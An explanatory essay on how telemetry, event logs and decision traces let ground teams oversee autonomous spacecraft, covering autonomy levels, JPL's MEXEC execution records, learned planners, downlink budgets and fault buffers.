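# Telemetry, logging and data sharing for the oversight of autonomous spacecraft

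## What is spacecraft telemetry, and what does autonomy change?

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and reports that a spacecraft sends to the ground, or to its crew if it has one. NASA's *Deep Space Network*, a chapter of the agency's online primer on space flight, uses the term for both engineering data, such as the temperatures of a spacecraft's parts, and science data, such as its pictures. Once a spacecraft has left for another planet, nobody can inspect it, so people on Earth rely almost entirely on telemetry and on what they can work out about its position and speed from its radio signal.

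Telemetry has three uses. Flight controllers use it to run the mission, checking that yesterday's commands worked and that the batteries hold enough charge for tomorrow's. After a failure, investigators use it to reconstruct what broke and in what order. It also provides evidence for holding operators and developers accountable, since a customer agency, a regulator or the owner of a nearby satellite may want to know what a spacecraft did and who was responsible.

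Responsibility is fairly easy to trace when every action follows from a command that somebody sent. On an autonomous spacecraft, onboard software chooses some of the actions, so the telemetry has to cover those choices as well as the state of the hardware.

### From a sensor to a screen

Take the temperature of a mirror. OTES, an infrared instrument that flew to the asteroid Bennu on NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft, measures it with a thermistor, a resistor whose resistance changes with temperature. The instrument passes a current of about one milliampere through the sensor, and a converter turns the resulting voltage into a whole number between 0 and 65,535. Only this raw count needs to travel to Earth. NASA publishes the formula for turning it back into a temperature, and for a count of 50,000 (illustrative, not a flight reading) it runs as follows:

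- Voltage: 5 × 50,000 / 65,536 − 2.5 = 1.31 volts.
- Resistance of the circuit: 1.31 volts / 0.0010041 amperes ≈ 1,309 ohms.
- Resistance of the thermistor alone, after allowing for a fixed 2,490-ohm resistor wired in parallel with it: 2,490 × 1,309 / (2,490 − 1,309) ≈ 2,760 ohms.
- Temperature: 1 / (A + B ln R + C (ln R)³) − 273.15 ≈ 26.7 °C, where R is the thermistor's resistance and A, B and C are constants from the calibration of that one sensor.

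The figure on the operator's screen therefore depends partly on tables kept on the ground, and a wrong constant in them will give a wrong temperature even if the sensor is working properly. The current is also uncertain. The instrument can measure it against a 2,320-ohm reference resistor, and the value used above is the nominal one for when that check is not in use.

On a typical deep-space mission, the spacecraft's central computer collects readings from the instruments and subsystems and formats them for transmission, according to NASA. The same computer keeps time and interprets commands. NASA's *Telecom* describes the next steps. The computer puts the readings into packets, which are blocks of data from one instrument or subsystem, each with a label that identifies its contents and size. Packets go into frames, and a known pattern of bits marks the start of each frame. The radio, which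 may have no more than 20 watts of power, sends the frames to Earth in a transmission called the downlink. The large antennas of the Deep Space Network, in California, Spain and Australia, pick up the signal, recover the bits and pass them to the mission's team. The team's software uses the label to look up which bits belong to which measurement.

Each measurement then appears in its own channel, a single measured or computed quantity reported as a series of values over time. In NASA's made-up example, channel T-1234 always shows the temperature of the hydrazine tank. The Cassini mission to Saturn had more than 13,000 measurements, so a good dictionary matters. MIT's telemetry list for ACIS, a camera on the Chandra X-ray telescope, describes channel 1CBAT as "Camera Body Temp. A", in degrees Celsius, and places the sensor on a named face of the aluminium body. The channel is eight bits long,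 which allows only 256 distinct values, so its readings are far coarser than the mirror reading above.

*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes channels as the oldest and still the most widely used form of spacecraft data. JPL engineers found pure time series limiting and added other types of data. In F Prime, JPL's framework for flight software, a channel sample consists of an identifier, a time and a value, according to NASA JPL's *Data Constructs*. Components on board may update a value at any time, but a database holds the current one and sends it down at a set rate. A spike that comes and goes between two transmissions may therefore leave no trace in the channel.

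An event record fills some of that gap. It is a time-stamped message that flight software writes when something happens, such as a camera resetting or a command finishing. F Prime gives each event a severity, from "diagnostic" through low and high warnings to "fatal", which means the system must reboot. It has a separate category for command execution. Diagnostic events usually stay on board. NASA JPL leaves the choice of severity to the system's designer, so what investigators can later read depends partly on a guess made years earlier about what would matter.

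JPL missions also use engineering data products, which are larger files such as a snapshot of the computer's memory. In F Prime, the spacecraft stores these files on board and sends them down in order of priority, according to NASA JPL's *Data Products Functionality*. On the ground, software checks the data against limits and rules, such as a maximum voltage or a ban on two activities overlapping, and alerts an operator when one is broken.

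### Delay, fault protection and safe mode

Commands go the other way, by uplink. IEEE's *Space Communications* puts the signal delay at milliseconds for satellites in geostationary orbit and at tens of minutes for missions at Mars. The delay at Neptune, calculated from its distance, is about four hours each way. A controller who sees a battery failing there is seeing data that is four hours old, and any command sent in response will take another four hours to arrive.

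Spacecraft therefore carry fault protection, onboard functions that detect, isolate and respond to faults without waiting for the ground. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* lists the hazards that make it necessary: heat from the Sun, the cold of deep space, radiation, and human error in the command sequences and software updates that teams send up. The most general response is safe mode, in which the spacecraft stops its normal work, protects itself and waits for instructions. NASA's *Fault Protection*, a guide to preferred design practice, lists three requirements for safe mode: a safe state for the hardware, a working uplink and, with some exceptions, a working downlink. To enter safe mode, the spacecraft ends its stored command sequence and switches off equipment it can do without. The two radio links are a priority because the scheme relies on people on Earth to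 read the telemetry and work out what to do while the spacecraft waits.

A lander in trouble can usually stop, as Castano and colleagues point out in their 2021 study, but a spacecraft in the middle of a flyby cannot, and a slow response may lose the mission.

### Timed sequences and goals

Deep-space missions have traditionally run on timed sequences of commands, which can take years to prepare. According to *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), Cassini's planners fixed the trajectory ten years before the main mission, drafted the commands two years before it, and began the final revision about 20 weeks before each sequence ran. Running a sequence on board is simple. F Prime's sequencer sends one command, waits for the response, and then moves to the next command if the response reports success or ends the sequence if it reports failure.

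This also makes checking fairly simple. The team knows which tasks should run and when, so it can compute a simulated outcome, called a predict, to compare with telemetry. There is usually only one predict. If the temperatures, voltages and event records in the telemetry match it, the operators can be confident that the sequence ran as intended.

Under goal-based operation, the team sends the spacecraft goals, priorities and constraints, and an onboard planner turns these into a schedule and revises it in flight. The 2021 JPL study works through an invented tour of Neptune and its moon Triton. In one scenario, the spacecraft is mapping Triton when its detection software finds a plume. The planner interrupts the mapping, points the cameras and a spectrometer at the plume, and reschedules the rest of the mapping to lose as little coverage as possible. In another, a camera resets and an observation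 runs long, so the planner keeps the observations that no later flyby can repeat and skips lower-priority targets.

The telemetry from one flyby might thus show a complete map, a map with a hole in it and some pictures of a plume, or a shortened list of targets. Any of these could be correct. Castano and colleagues stress that small differences in the state of the spacecraft or its surroundings can lead to drastically different courses of action that all carry out the operators' intent. A single prediction is then of little use, so ground teams have to compare the telemetry with a large set of simulated outcomes. They also have to work out why the software chose this schedule over the others, which was rarely a question before.

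Answering that question requires data that older missions had no need to send, such as the planner's inputs when it changed the schedule, or the image in which the detector found a plume. A decision trace is a record of what an autonomous system took in, the options it considered, what it chose and what it did. The 2021 study observes that long delays and narrow radio links are the main reasons for putting autonomy on board, but a narrow link may not have room for the trace.

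### How a planner can hide a fault

Autonomy makes it easier for operators to estimate a spacecraft's temperatures, power and data storage, because a planner schedules activities to keep them within limits. But this can also hide a component that is wearing out. Castano and colleagues warn that onboard autonomy can mask a subsystem's underperformance by planning around it, for instance by rescheduling tasks when a resource runs short.

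Suppose, for example, that a spacecraft's solar panels should deliver 500 watt-hours over one orbit and the planned work takes 480, but the panels have degraded and deliver only 425. A spacecraft on a fixed sequence does all the work anyway, so its battery loses 55 watt-hours over the orbit instead of gaining the predicted 20. An engineer will probably notice that. An onboard planner that accounts for the lower supply drops an observation that would have used 60 watt-hours, so the battery gains 5 watt-hours and no battery alarm goes off. The only outward sign is the missing observation, and missing observations are ordinary under the workflow in the 2021 study, because scientists may include more goals than the spacecraft can fit and let the least important ones drop out.

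In this example, a channel for the panels' output would still show the loss, provided that the spacecraft sends it and somebody looks. But operators can no longer spot the fault simply by seeing the mission depart from its plan. Engineers for power, heat and data storage have a related problem, since the load on their equipment now depends on a schedule that nobody on the ground wrote. They need to know what the planner did to tell whether a battery is weak or was just used heavily.

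Castano and colleagues argue all this from how planners work and give no example from an actual flight. The mechanism is plausible enough that designers should plan for it, but how often it will matter in practice is still unknown.

### Levels of autonomy, and what each one reports

"Autonomous" covers a wide range, from a satellite that can only put itself into safe mode to one that sets its own mission. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, divide this range into six levels, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars. Baker works for the defence contractor BlueHalo and Phillips for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which sponsored the work. Each level specifies who acts and implies a reporting arrangement.

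| Level | What the spacecraft may do by itself | What it reports to the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0, basic controllability | Enter safe mode when something goes wrong | Telemetry, in contacts that the ground schedules and starts; people do all the analysis |
| 1, ground systems assistance | Little or nothing more | Continuing updates on its own assessment of its condition and surroundings, which operators check against other telemetry |
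| 2, advanced assistance | Forecast risks and draw up responses, without authority to carry them out | Forecasts and proposed responses, for the ground to evaluate, change and approve |
| 3, partial automation | Deal with faults and risks without approval | Its mission forecasts, and proposed plans for the mission that need approval |
| 4, full automation | Make and carry out plans for the mission | Actions and results, which operators review on a regular schedule |
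| 5, autonomous | Set the mission's parameters as well as its plans | Reports on request, with occasional checks by the ground |

A companion paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), applies the same levels unchanged to groups of satellites and adds parallel scales for ground stations and for the military users of the data. It also notes that from Level 3 upwards the spacecraft increasingly controls the communication, and that the content moves from near-raw data towards tasks, goals and finally strategy. The scale for ground stations matters for oversight because, if the software that reads the telemetry is itself at Level 4, the human operator receives that software's account of what the spacecraft's software reported.

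The levels are a rough guide. Baker and Phillips present them as a way to explain autonomy to lawmakers, officials and the public, and concede that the terms are loosely defined and give designers little help. They treat autonomy as a continuous scale and leave out how complex the task or the surroundings are. Other schemes exist; by Baker and Phillips's count, the European Space Agency has four levels for carrying out a mission, and a NASA team proposed seven for navigation alone in 2024. A Mars rover that steers itself around rocks but waits for Earth to plan its day does not fit neatly into any one row of the table.

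The more serious problem is that, on this scale, the ground monitors the spacecraft less closely as it gains authority. According to the JPL studies, though, operators of a self-planning spacecraft would need everything they needed before, plus an account of its decisions. Sparse reports may be enough for day-to-day operations. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe tested an extreme version, in which onboard software summarized the spacecraft's health and sent one of four radio tones. One tone might mean that all was well, another that the ground should make contact within a week. An investigator could learn almost nothing from such a tone. A report on request is also of little use unless the spacecraft kept the underlying record, and the levels don't require it to.

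Baker and Phillips hold that trust depends on people being able to understand a system's decisions, and Castano and colleagues count the lack of trust among the largest barriers to adopting onboard autonomy. However, more trust is not always better, as the example of the planner with the failing solar panels shows. Trust is calibrated when how much an operator relies on a system matches how well it performs in the situation at hand. An operator with calibrated trust steps in when the planner does badly and otherwise leaves it alone.

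## What should an autonomous spacecraft record?

Designers have to settle the contents of a decision trace before they know what will go wrong. They can predict fairly well, though, which questions people will ask about a puzzling decision, and work back to the entries that would answer them. For the imagined Neptune mission in the 2021 study by Castano and colleagues, the questions and entries might look like this:

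| Question | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What did the spacecraft sense? | The readings or images behind the decision, with their times | The image in which the detector found a plume |
| What did its software take to be true? | Estimated states and detections, with their uncertainty | Plume present; battery 60% full |
| Which goals and limits applied? | Goals, priorities and constraints in force at that moment | Map Triton, but keep the battery above 40% |
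| What else could it have done? | Rejected options, and what ruled each one out | A low-priority target, dropped for lack of time |
| What did it command? | Each command, its time, and the software or person that issued it | Fault protection stops an observation |
| What happened next? | The equipment's response, the states afterwards, and whether the spacecraft met the goal | The camera reports success, but the images are useless |
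| What was it running? | Versions of software and models, and the parameter values in use | The detector's threshold |
| What did people do? | Human commands and overrides, and the warnings that people saw and acknowledged | A controller lowers a target's priority |

Ordinary missions already record much of this as channels, event records and command logs. Most of the additions are in the rows on goals, rejected options and versions.

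### Entries that are easy to leave out

An autonomous spacecraft should record its decisions to do nothing, because they can matter as much as its actions. Castano and colleagues point out that if the plume detector examines Triton and finds no plume, there may have been none, the detection threshold may have been too high, or the sensor's gain may have been wrong. Sending home every image to settle the question would usually use too much of the radio link's capacity. In another of their scenarios, the software looks for a sudden rearrangement of Neptune's magnetic field lines and discards the detailed data if it finds none, so nobody can check whether it missed one.

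A short log entry for each negative result would help. It could give the time, the detector's score, the threshold and the gain, which together take up far less space than an image. The spacecraft could also keep a small random sample of the data it would otherwise discard, so that scientists can estimate how often the detector misses something.

The threshold in that entry should be the one the detector used, which may differ from the one the ground sent. The software that Castano and colleagues built to interpret telemetry allows for the possibility that the spacecraft failed to apply a commanded threshold correctly. In that case, the uplink log would still show the commanded value, and anyone who relied on it would be misled. Some settings never appear in an uplink log because the spacecraft chooses them. In one scenario, the onboard software adjusts a camera's exposure time, and the number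 of exposures it combines, to suit the noise in the images.

Deciding how much to record about rejected options is harder. Ten observations can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders, which is too many for an engineer to review, and most planners examine only a fraction of the possibilities. A workable compromise is to record each goal the planner left out, along with the constraint that blocked it or the higher-priority goal that replaced it. Scientists are most likely to ask why their observation didn't happen, and this record would answer that question.

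An observation can also stop halfway for different reasons. In one of the Neptune scenarios, a camera is working during an engine burn when power use rises unexpectedly. Fault protection interrupts the observation, and the planner reschedules it. In the camera's own data, this might look the same as an observation that the planner abandoned or a controller cancelled. If every command carries a label for its source, an investigator can tell which of these happened.

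Human actions belong in the same chronological record as the software's actions. Otherwise, an investigator might blame the planner for skipping a target when a controller had lowered that target's priority an hour earlier. Each warning needs two entries, one for when the system displayed it and one for when somebody acknowledged it. An acknowledgement does not prove that the operator understood the warning, but without that entry an investigator cannot tell whether somebody dismissed the warning or nobody saw it.

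Part of the record has to come from the ground. Castano and colleagues observe that missions do not currently write down how their goals relate to one another, such as which should give way to which, and that these relationships come up in team discussions instead. A planner has no access to those discussions, so the team has to spell out the priorities before sending them up. The study proposes a tool for this that also keeps a history of who wrote each task, much as programmers track changes to code. If the spacecraft's records include the identifier of the goal set on board at the time, an investigator can trace an odd choice back to the person who wrote the goal and ask what they meant.

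### The record of a task in MEXEC

MEXEC (Multi-mission Executive) is planning and execution software from JPL. It combines an onboard planner with an executive that runs and monitors tasks, delaying any whose conditions are not yet met. According to JPL, engineers integrated MEXEC with the flight software of ASTERIA, a CubeSat (a small satellite built from standard cube-shaped units), and used it in operations.

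A 2024 paper by Sriramya Bhamidipati, Castano and colleagues defines a detailed record of what MEXEC does. Software on the ground assembles this "as-executed" record from event records, channels and models of the spacecraft. Although MEXEC has flown, the team has tried this way of recording its behaviour only on simulated flybys of Neptune and Triton, not on data from ASTERIA.

The basic unit is the task, for example "take three images with the wide-angle camera". Each task has an identifier, a priority, the constraints that must hold for it to run, and the effects that it should have on the spacecraft. As it runs, a task passes through six modes, and the record gives the time of each transition. For the three images, it might read as follows:

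| Mode | What happens | Time (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The task waits for its starting conditions to hold | 10:00:00 |
| Command dispatch | The executive sends the command and begins to monitor conditions that must hold throughout | 10:04:00 |
| Command running | The camera has the command and takes the images | 10:04:02 |
| Wait end | The camera reports that it has finished, and the executive waits for the task's end condition | 10:04:32 |
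| Cleanup | The executive carries out any closing steps | 10:04:35 |
| Complete | The task ends | 10:04:36 |

A task's recorded start is when it enters "command running" and its recorded end is when it enters "complete", so this one lasted 34 seconds. Those two times don't show the four minutes that the task spent waiting. If the pictures show the wrong part of Triton, the wait is probably the reason, and the next step is to find out which condition was met late.

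Recording a task's mode also helps engineers find the cause of a failure, because an entry of "failed" alone doesn't show whether the task was dispatched. A task that times out in idle never met its starting conditions, perhaps because the battery was too low. If a task fails after dispatch, the camera may have returned an error or not answered before the time limit, which suggests a problem with the camera or its connection to the computer.

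Alongside the tasks, the record holds timelines, each of which follows one state of the spacecraft, such as its battery charge or free storage. Every timeline has a name and a numerical identifier, which is positive for states that sensors report and negative for states that MEXEC manages internally. This distinction matters because the executive can use either a reported value or one it calculated from a model of the spacecraft when it checks whether a task may run. If it starts an observation with a nearly empty battery, engineers need to know which kind of value it used, because they would fix a bad sensor and a bad model in different ways.

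Ground software then adds its own estimate of each state. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model's forecast with noisy measurements to give a mean and a measure of uncertainty. The estimate can fill gaps in the telemetry, and it shows how closely the planner's model of a task matched what happened to the spacecraft. But the spacecraft did not report the estimate, and a reader who mistook it for a measurement could end up using the model as evidence that the model was right. The 2024 format makes this mistake easier to avoid by storing estimates and reported values in separate fields.

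The record's most valuable feature is probably its two entries for success. The task result records whether the executive completed the task without an error or a broken constraint, and the overall result records whether the task achieved its scientific purpose. Castano and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that is vibrating badly when MEXEC commands its camera to take three images. The camera accepts the command, takes the images and reports that it has finished. The task result is a success because every transition went through, but the overall result is a failure because the images are too blurred for the scientists to use.

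With only the first entry, the log would show three good pictures. The error could spread, because the planner uses the executive's updates to decide whether to replan, and it has no reason to repeat an observation that seems to have worked. A person has to look at the images, or software has to measure their sharpness, before the overall result can be filled in. If that happens on the ground, the flyby may already be over. An onboard check would catch the problem sooner, but it would be another automated judgement that needs a record. Even in the 2024 paper, the score for comparing a flight with its predicted outcomes does not account for tasks whose two results disagree, a problem the team left for later work.

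Against the full list of questions, the MEXEC record is strong on what the spacecraft did and what followed, but weaker on how it chose what to do. The paper covers execution, not planning, so its task entries do not include the goals that the planner passed over or the reasons for passing them over. A separate JPL tool provides some of this information by replaying the planner's successive plans next to the tasks that ran. The fields that the paper describes also do not include software and model versions or the names of people who intervened. A complete decision trace would need to get all of this information from other sources.

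### Decisions by a neural network

MEXEC's constraints are readable because engineers wrote them. If a task waits because the battery is below 40%, the spacecraft can record that reason explicitly. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights. The weights produce the output jointly, so an engineer generally can't point to one of them as the reason for a choice. Saving all the network's internal values when it makes a decision would therefore use a lot of storage without explaining much.

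Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*, describe a system that shows the difficulty. They trained a planner for a simulated 330-kilogram Earth-observing satellite by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The training algorithm, PPO, usually trains a neural network. At each step, the planner could photograph one of the next 20 strips of ground within reach, turn to the Sun to charge the battery, slow its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn the satellite), or send data to Earth. The strips were 100 to 1,500 kilometres long and had priorities between 0 and 1.

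The trained planner earned about 0.7 points of reward per strip, compared with about 0.5 for random choices. It also learned to avoid long strips without being told to. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depended on a strip's priority but not its length. The timings support their explanation. Each strip took three minutes of preparation, followed by imaging at 3 kilometres per second, so the longest strips occupied the satellite for about 11.3 minutes and the shortest for about 3.6. For example, one of the longest strips with a priority of 0.9 would earn about 0.08 points per minute, while one of the shortest with a priority of only 0.5 would earn about 0.14.

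A log of inputs and outputs would show that the planner passed over the important long strip for the less important short one, but not why. Ludwig and colleagues could explain the habit because they knew how they had set up the reward, though their explanation is still an inference about the training, even if a good one. Another engineer reading the same log might conclude that the planner avoids long strips to save battery power, which sounds just as reasonable but may well be wrong.

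An engineer can test such an explanation by running the same planner again on the ground with the same list of strips but a full battery. If it still picks the short strip, the battery probably wasn't the reason. The test only works if the spacecraft kept the exact inputs and the team can identify and reload the exact version of the network. Castano and colleagues come to a related conclusion in their 2021 study about planners that run on rules of thumb. When engineers cannot model the logic of such a planner, they can run the same onboard code, which reproduces its behaviour more faithfully but is much harder to interpret.

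For each decision by a network, the spacecraft should log the inputs, the output, the scores of the leading alternatives if the network produces them, the network's confidence and the model version. This takes little data in the strip-imaging example, where the inputs are a few states of the satellite and the details of 20 strips. A network that works on images requires far more. Any explanation that software or an engineer produces afterwards should go in a separate field with its own date and author, because it could otherwise be mistaken for part of the original record.

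Confidence in a decision comes from the same network that made the decision, and it can be high in situations the training never covered. It becomes useful when a team compares many decisions with what happened. If a plume detector is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, operators know to discount the figure.

A version number is not enough to identify software that keeps learning in flight. Ludwig and colleagues tested two fault-detection programs, TRIAD and ADTM, on simulated telemetry from 50 normal orbits and three orbits in which a reaction wheel had about ten times the friction of a new one. TRIAD consistently detected the friction, while ADTM missed it. Further tuning of TRIAD's sensitivity removed its few false alarms. A log entry of "no fault found" therefore means little without the detector's name and sensitivity setting. TRIAD can also keep updating its model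 of normal behaviour as new data arrive. After a year in orbit, a detector that does this will differ from its launch version and may treat slowly worsening friction as normal. To reproduce its results, engineers would need either regular snapshots of what it had learned or the launch version and all the data it had learned from since.

Ludwig and colleagues want their system to give operators clear justifications for its decisions. The component meant to do this, the autonomy executive, exists only as a design. It would work from a table that connects possible causes, symptoms and responses. For a faulty reaction wheel, the table lists two responses, switching to a backup wheel or adopting a policy of choosing tasks that need less agile pointing, and the executive would use a priority number to choose between them. A log from the executive could record both options and the number that determined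 the choice. It could also show that the executive obeyed the project's rule against the software switching permanently to a backup wheel by itself. The learned planner underneath would still choose which strips to target, and operators would get no readable reasons for those choices.

### Existing rules and proposals

Under NASA's human-rating rules, a space system that carries people must make it possible to use health and status data from critical systems, including performance data, to resolve anomalies during and after a mission (NASA, 2023). The 2023 standard took this requirement unchanged from an older rulebook, NPR 8705.2. NASA reasons that such data might prevent an abort or stop a problem from becoming a catastrophe. It lets each programme decide which data to make available, and it deliberately does not specify a crash-survivable recorder.

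*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets the same requirement for most of the systems that NASA plans to use for crewed missions beyond low Earth orbit. It also requires the programme's technical authorities, the officials responsible for engineering, safety and health standards, to agree to the choice of data. They could use that power to ask for a decision trace, but the requirement does not oblige them to.

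"Health and status" suggests temperatures, pressures and voltages. A programme could argue from the wording either that a planner's rejected options count as data on system performance or that they do not. The standard's definition of "autonomous", the ability to operate independently of systems on Earth, does not settle the question. Under that definition, a capsule that its crew flies by hand with the radio off would be autonomous, but a satellite whose software picks every target would not be if it relied on a ground station.

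Other parts of the standard cover events that investigators would want to know about. NASA requires crewed systems to detect and announce faults in critical systems, and to let the crew override high-level automation when switching to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophe. Systems must also tolerate at least one accidental action by an operator, including operators in the control centre. These provisions do not require a log of the announcement, the override or the accidental command.

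Bayt's document also shows why software versions matter on a spacecraft with backup computers. If every computer runs the same software, one unexpected condition can make them all fail at once, which the document calls the most insidious failure mode. An investigator who suspects this kind of failure needs to know which software version each computer was running, but the requirement on health and status data does not mention versions.

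Europe's packet standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-41, covers how data travel and leaves most of the content to the mission. It defines services that spacecraft and ground systems can share, including one for housekeeping reports, which carry regular parameter values, and one for event reports. A mission could put a decision trace into these packets by sending an event report each time the planner changes its schedule, but it would have to define that report itself.

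The closest thing to a requirement for decision data comes from robotics. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and data on the robot's internal state. An investigator would need the internal data to work out why a robot acted as it did. The proposal was meant for robots that work among people and can injure them, and it does not bind any space mission.

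NASA's data requirement does not mention the goals and limits in force, the rejected options, the versions of models and parameters, or the acknowledgement of warnings. The European standard lets each mission decide whether to record such information. Individual programmes may well record some of it, since they must also meet many other NASA standards and a customer can ask for more in a contract. A programme that wants a full decision trace has to specify it while engineers are still designing the flight software, because a software update sent after a failure cannot recover data the spacecraft never stored.

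## How do records survive and reach the ground?

People on Earth can't use a decision trace until the spacecraft transmits it. The trace shares a radio link with the science data, and scientists want as much of that link's capacity as they can get. Engineering data may receive only a small percentage of the capacity, according to Castano and colleagues.

A data budget compares what a spacecraft produces with what its link can carry. Suppose that a spacecraft samples 500 channels of 16 bits each, 10 times a second (all figures illustrative):

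- Data rate: 500 × 16 × 10 = 80,000 bits per second, or 80 kbit/s.
- Volume per day: 80,000 × 86,400 / 8 = 864 million bytes, or 864 MB.
- Time to send one day's data at 2 kbit/s: 80 / 2 = 40 days.

Sending one day's data takes 40 days only if the link runs around the clock and carries nothing else. If engineering data get 5% of the link, it will take 800 days.

A link of 2 kbit/s is realistic. NASA's New Horizons probe sent data at about 38 kbit/s when it passed Jupiter in 2007, but averaged only about 2 kbit/s after it passed Pluto, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Data Collection*. It needed both of its transmitters and NASA's largest antennas to reach even that rate. The last data from its July 2015 Pluto flyby reached Earth in late 2016.

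Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the missions that most need autonomy can usually send the least data about it. New Horizons is an example. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes about 170 predefined rules by which the probe responds to faults. In flyby mode, the probe cannot enter safe mode and has to handle every fault itself while continuing its observations, until it leaves flyby mode or a timer runs out. Without special priority, the record of a fault response at Pluto would have joined a queue of data that took more than a year to clear.

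The size of a decision trace depends on the kind of autonomy. Eight bits can identify one of 170 rules, so a log entry with the rule, the time and a few readings might need 200 bits, which take a tenth of a second to send at 2 kbit/s. If a planner uses the state of the whole spacecraft, a snapshot of 500 channels takes four seconds to send each time it replans. A plume detector's input image, with a million pixels of 12 bits each, takes 100 minutes.

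### What slow sampling misses

The simplest way to stay within the budget is to sample less often. Mandrake (2019), in *Autonomy for Space Exploration*, a set of slides from JPL, describes engineers manually assigning channels to high, medium and low recording rates, with samples about 1 second, 6 seconds or more than 10 seconds apart. A short fault can begin and end between two samples. If it lasts 80 milliseconds and starts at a random moment, a channel sampled once a second has an 80 in 1,000 chance of catching it, or 8%. For the same 500 channels and 2 kbit/s link, the trade-off looks like this:

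| Time between samples | Chance of catching an 80-millisecond fault | Time to send one day's data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 80% | 40 days |
| 1 second | 8% | 4 days |
| 6 seconds | 1.3% | 16 hours |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 9.6 hours |

Even the fastest sampling rate in the table misses one such fault in five. When a sample does catch the fault, it shows up as a single odd reading, which an engineer may dismiss as noise. Mandrake quotes the team behind GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure Earth's gravity, as wondering "if our telemetry even captured the anomaly itself", but he gives no figures for how often telemetry misses anomalies.

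The European Cooperation for Space Standardization's spacecraft operability standard, ECSS (2025), requires a partial remedy. If an operationally important quantity can change faster than the telemetry samples it, the spacecraft must store the event and report the stored value. The standard's example is the current that fires an explosive device. A circuit that holds the highest current since the last report would reveal a spike and add only one number to each report. It would not show exactly when the spike occurred or how long it lasted, and this approach only helps on channels that engineers chose in advance.

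### Recording more than the link can carry

A spacecraft can also record at the full rate, send a thinned-out version, and keep the rest in case operators request it. The main constraint is then memory rather than the link. ECSS requires enough storage for all the engineering telemetry generated during the longest period the spacecraft must be able to operate without contact. For deep-space missions, that is typically 10 days plus the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with the radio link. At 864 MB a day, the 10 days alone produce 8.6 GB, slightly more than the entire capacity of New Horizons' 64-gigabit recorder, which must also hold science data. Operators must also identify which minutes they want before the spacecraft overwrites them.

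A circular buffer needs far less memory. It holds, say, the last 60 seconds of data, with each new sample replacing the oldest. When a trigger fires, for example because a voltage crosses a limit, the spacecraft records for a few more seconds and then freezes the buffer. At 80 kbit/s, the 60 seconds occupy 600 kB and take 40 minutes to send over the 2 kbit/s link. Any earlier data is lost, and the spacecraft needs a spare buffer to record a second fault.

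The buffer matters because it contains data from before the trigger. Mandrake describes a JPL idea called ON-WATCH, in which the spacecraft records faster when its state looks unusual. Without a buffer, the faster recording would start too late to capture an 80-millisecond fault, though it would help with longer ones. ECSS also requires a diagnostic mode, which lets the ground choose channels to sample at a high rate, but this helps only if the fault happens again.

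Another way to save space is to keep detail only around events. Mobility Engineering's *Program Summarizes Operational Data From a Complex System* (2000) describes software that identifies the sensor behind each event and gathers high-rate data from it and from causally related sensors. Between events, the software records low-rate snapshots of all channels. But engineers have to know beforehand which sensors are related. If a failing heater disturbs a camera through a shared power supply that nobody listed, the software won't gather high-rate data from the heater.

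Onboard summaries save even more. According to JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, the four radio tones of Deep Space 1 are so simple that small antennas and low-cost receivers can detect them, which frees the large antennas for other spacecraft. The spacecraft should still keep the underlying data until the ground has had a chance to request them. ECSS requires that the ground be able to request the raw data whenever a spacecraft processes its measurements on board. It also rules out reports that contain only the change in a value since the last report. Such reports are compact, but a single lost packet could make all later values wrong.

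The team then has to decide which data to send first. Under the ECSS standard, missions divide the link into virtual channels, which are separate streams for classes of data such as live engineering telemetry, stored telemetry and science. Controllers can change each stream's share of the link during the mission. After the Pluto flyby, the New Horizons team first brought down a "browse" set, compressed so heavily that it lost some detail. All of that set had arrived before the end of 2015, and the complete data followed. For oversight, a sensible order would be the log of faults and decisions, then any frozen buffers, then routine channels. The spacecraft may overwrite data at the back of the queue before sending them.

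ECSS requires a spacecraft in safe mode to be able to send its critical event log within a mission-specific time. ECSS (2024), a draft revision of the European packet standard, would add a common service for managing a log of critical packets.

A spacecraft should transmit during any landing or engine burn it might not survive, since a crash could also destroy its memory. Mars Polar Lander sent nothing during its descent in 1999, which left investigators without flight data on its loss. Live transmission takes power and time on large ground antennas, and a spacecraft with a fixed antenna may have to turn its instruments away from their target to point the antenna at Earth. The final readings may still be lost, because a frame of 8,000 bits takes four seconds to send at 2 kbit/s and the transmitter could fail before the frame is complete.

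ECSS requires a spacecraft to send, at a minimum, live data on the condition of its computer and radio whenever a transmitter is on, even if the main software has stopped. The spacecraft does not store these high-priority packets, so they are lost unless someone receives them as they are sent.

### Triggers and unknown faults

Engineers set triggers for the faults they can think of. ECSS requires enough telemetry to diagnose any failure identified in the designers' failure analysis, but this requirement doesn't cover failures the analysis missed.

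Suppose a loose connector cuts the voltage to a star tracker, the camera that tells a spacecraft which way it is facing, for 80 milliseconds every three hours. The star tracker normally keeps working. The designers were worried about worn reaction wheels, so they set the 60-second buffer to freeze only when the current in a wheel passes a limit. The spacecraft therefore overwrites the record of each dropout within a minute. Two months later, a dropout in the middle of a turn upsets the star tracker, the spacecraft loses its orientation, and the wheel current passes the limit. The frozen buffer shows high wheel current and one brief dip in voltage. An investigator could easily blame the wheel, because the records of nearly 500 earlier dips that would have pointed to the connector are gone.

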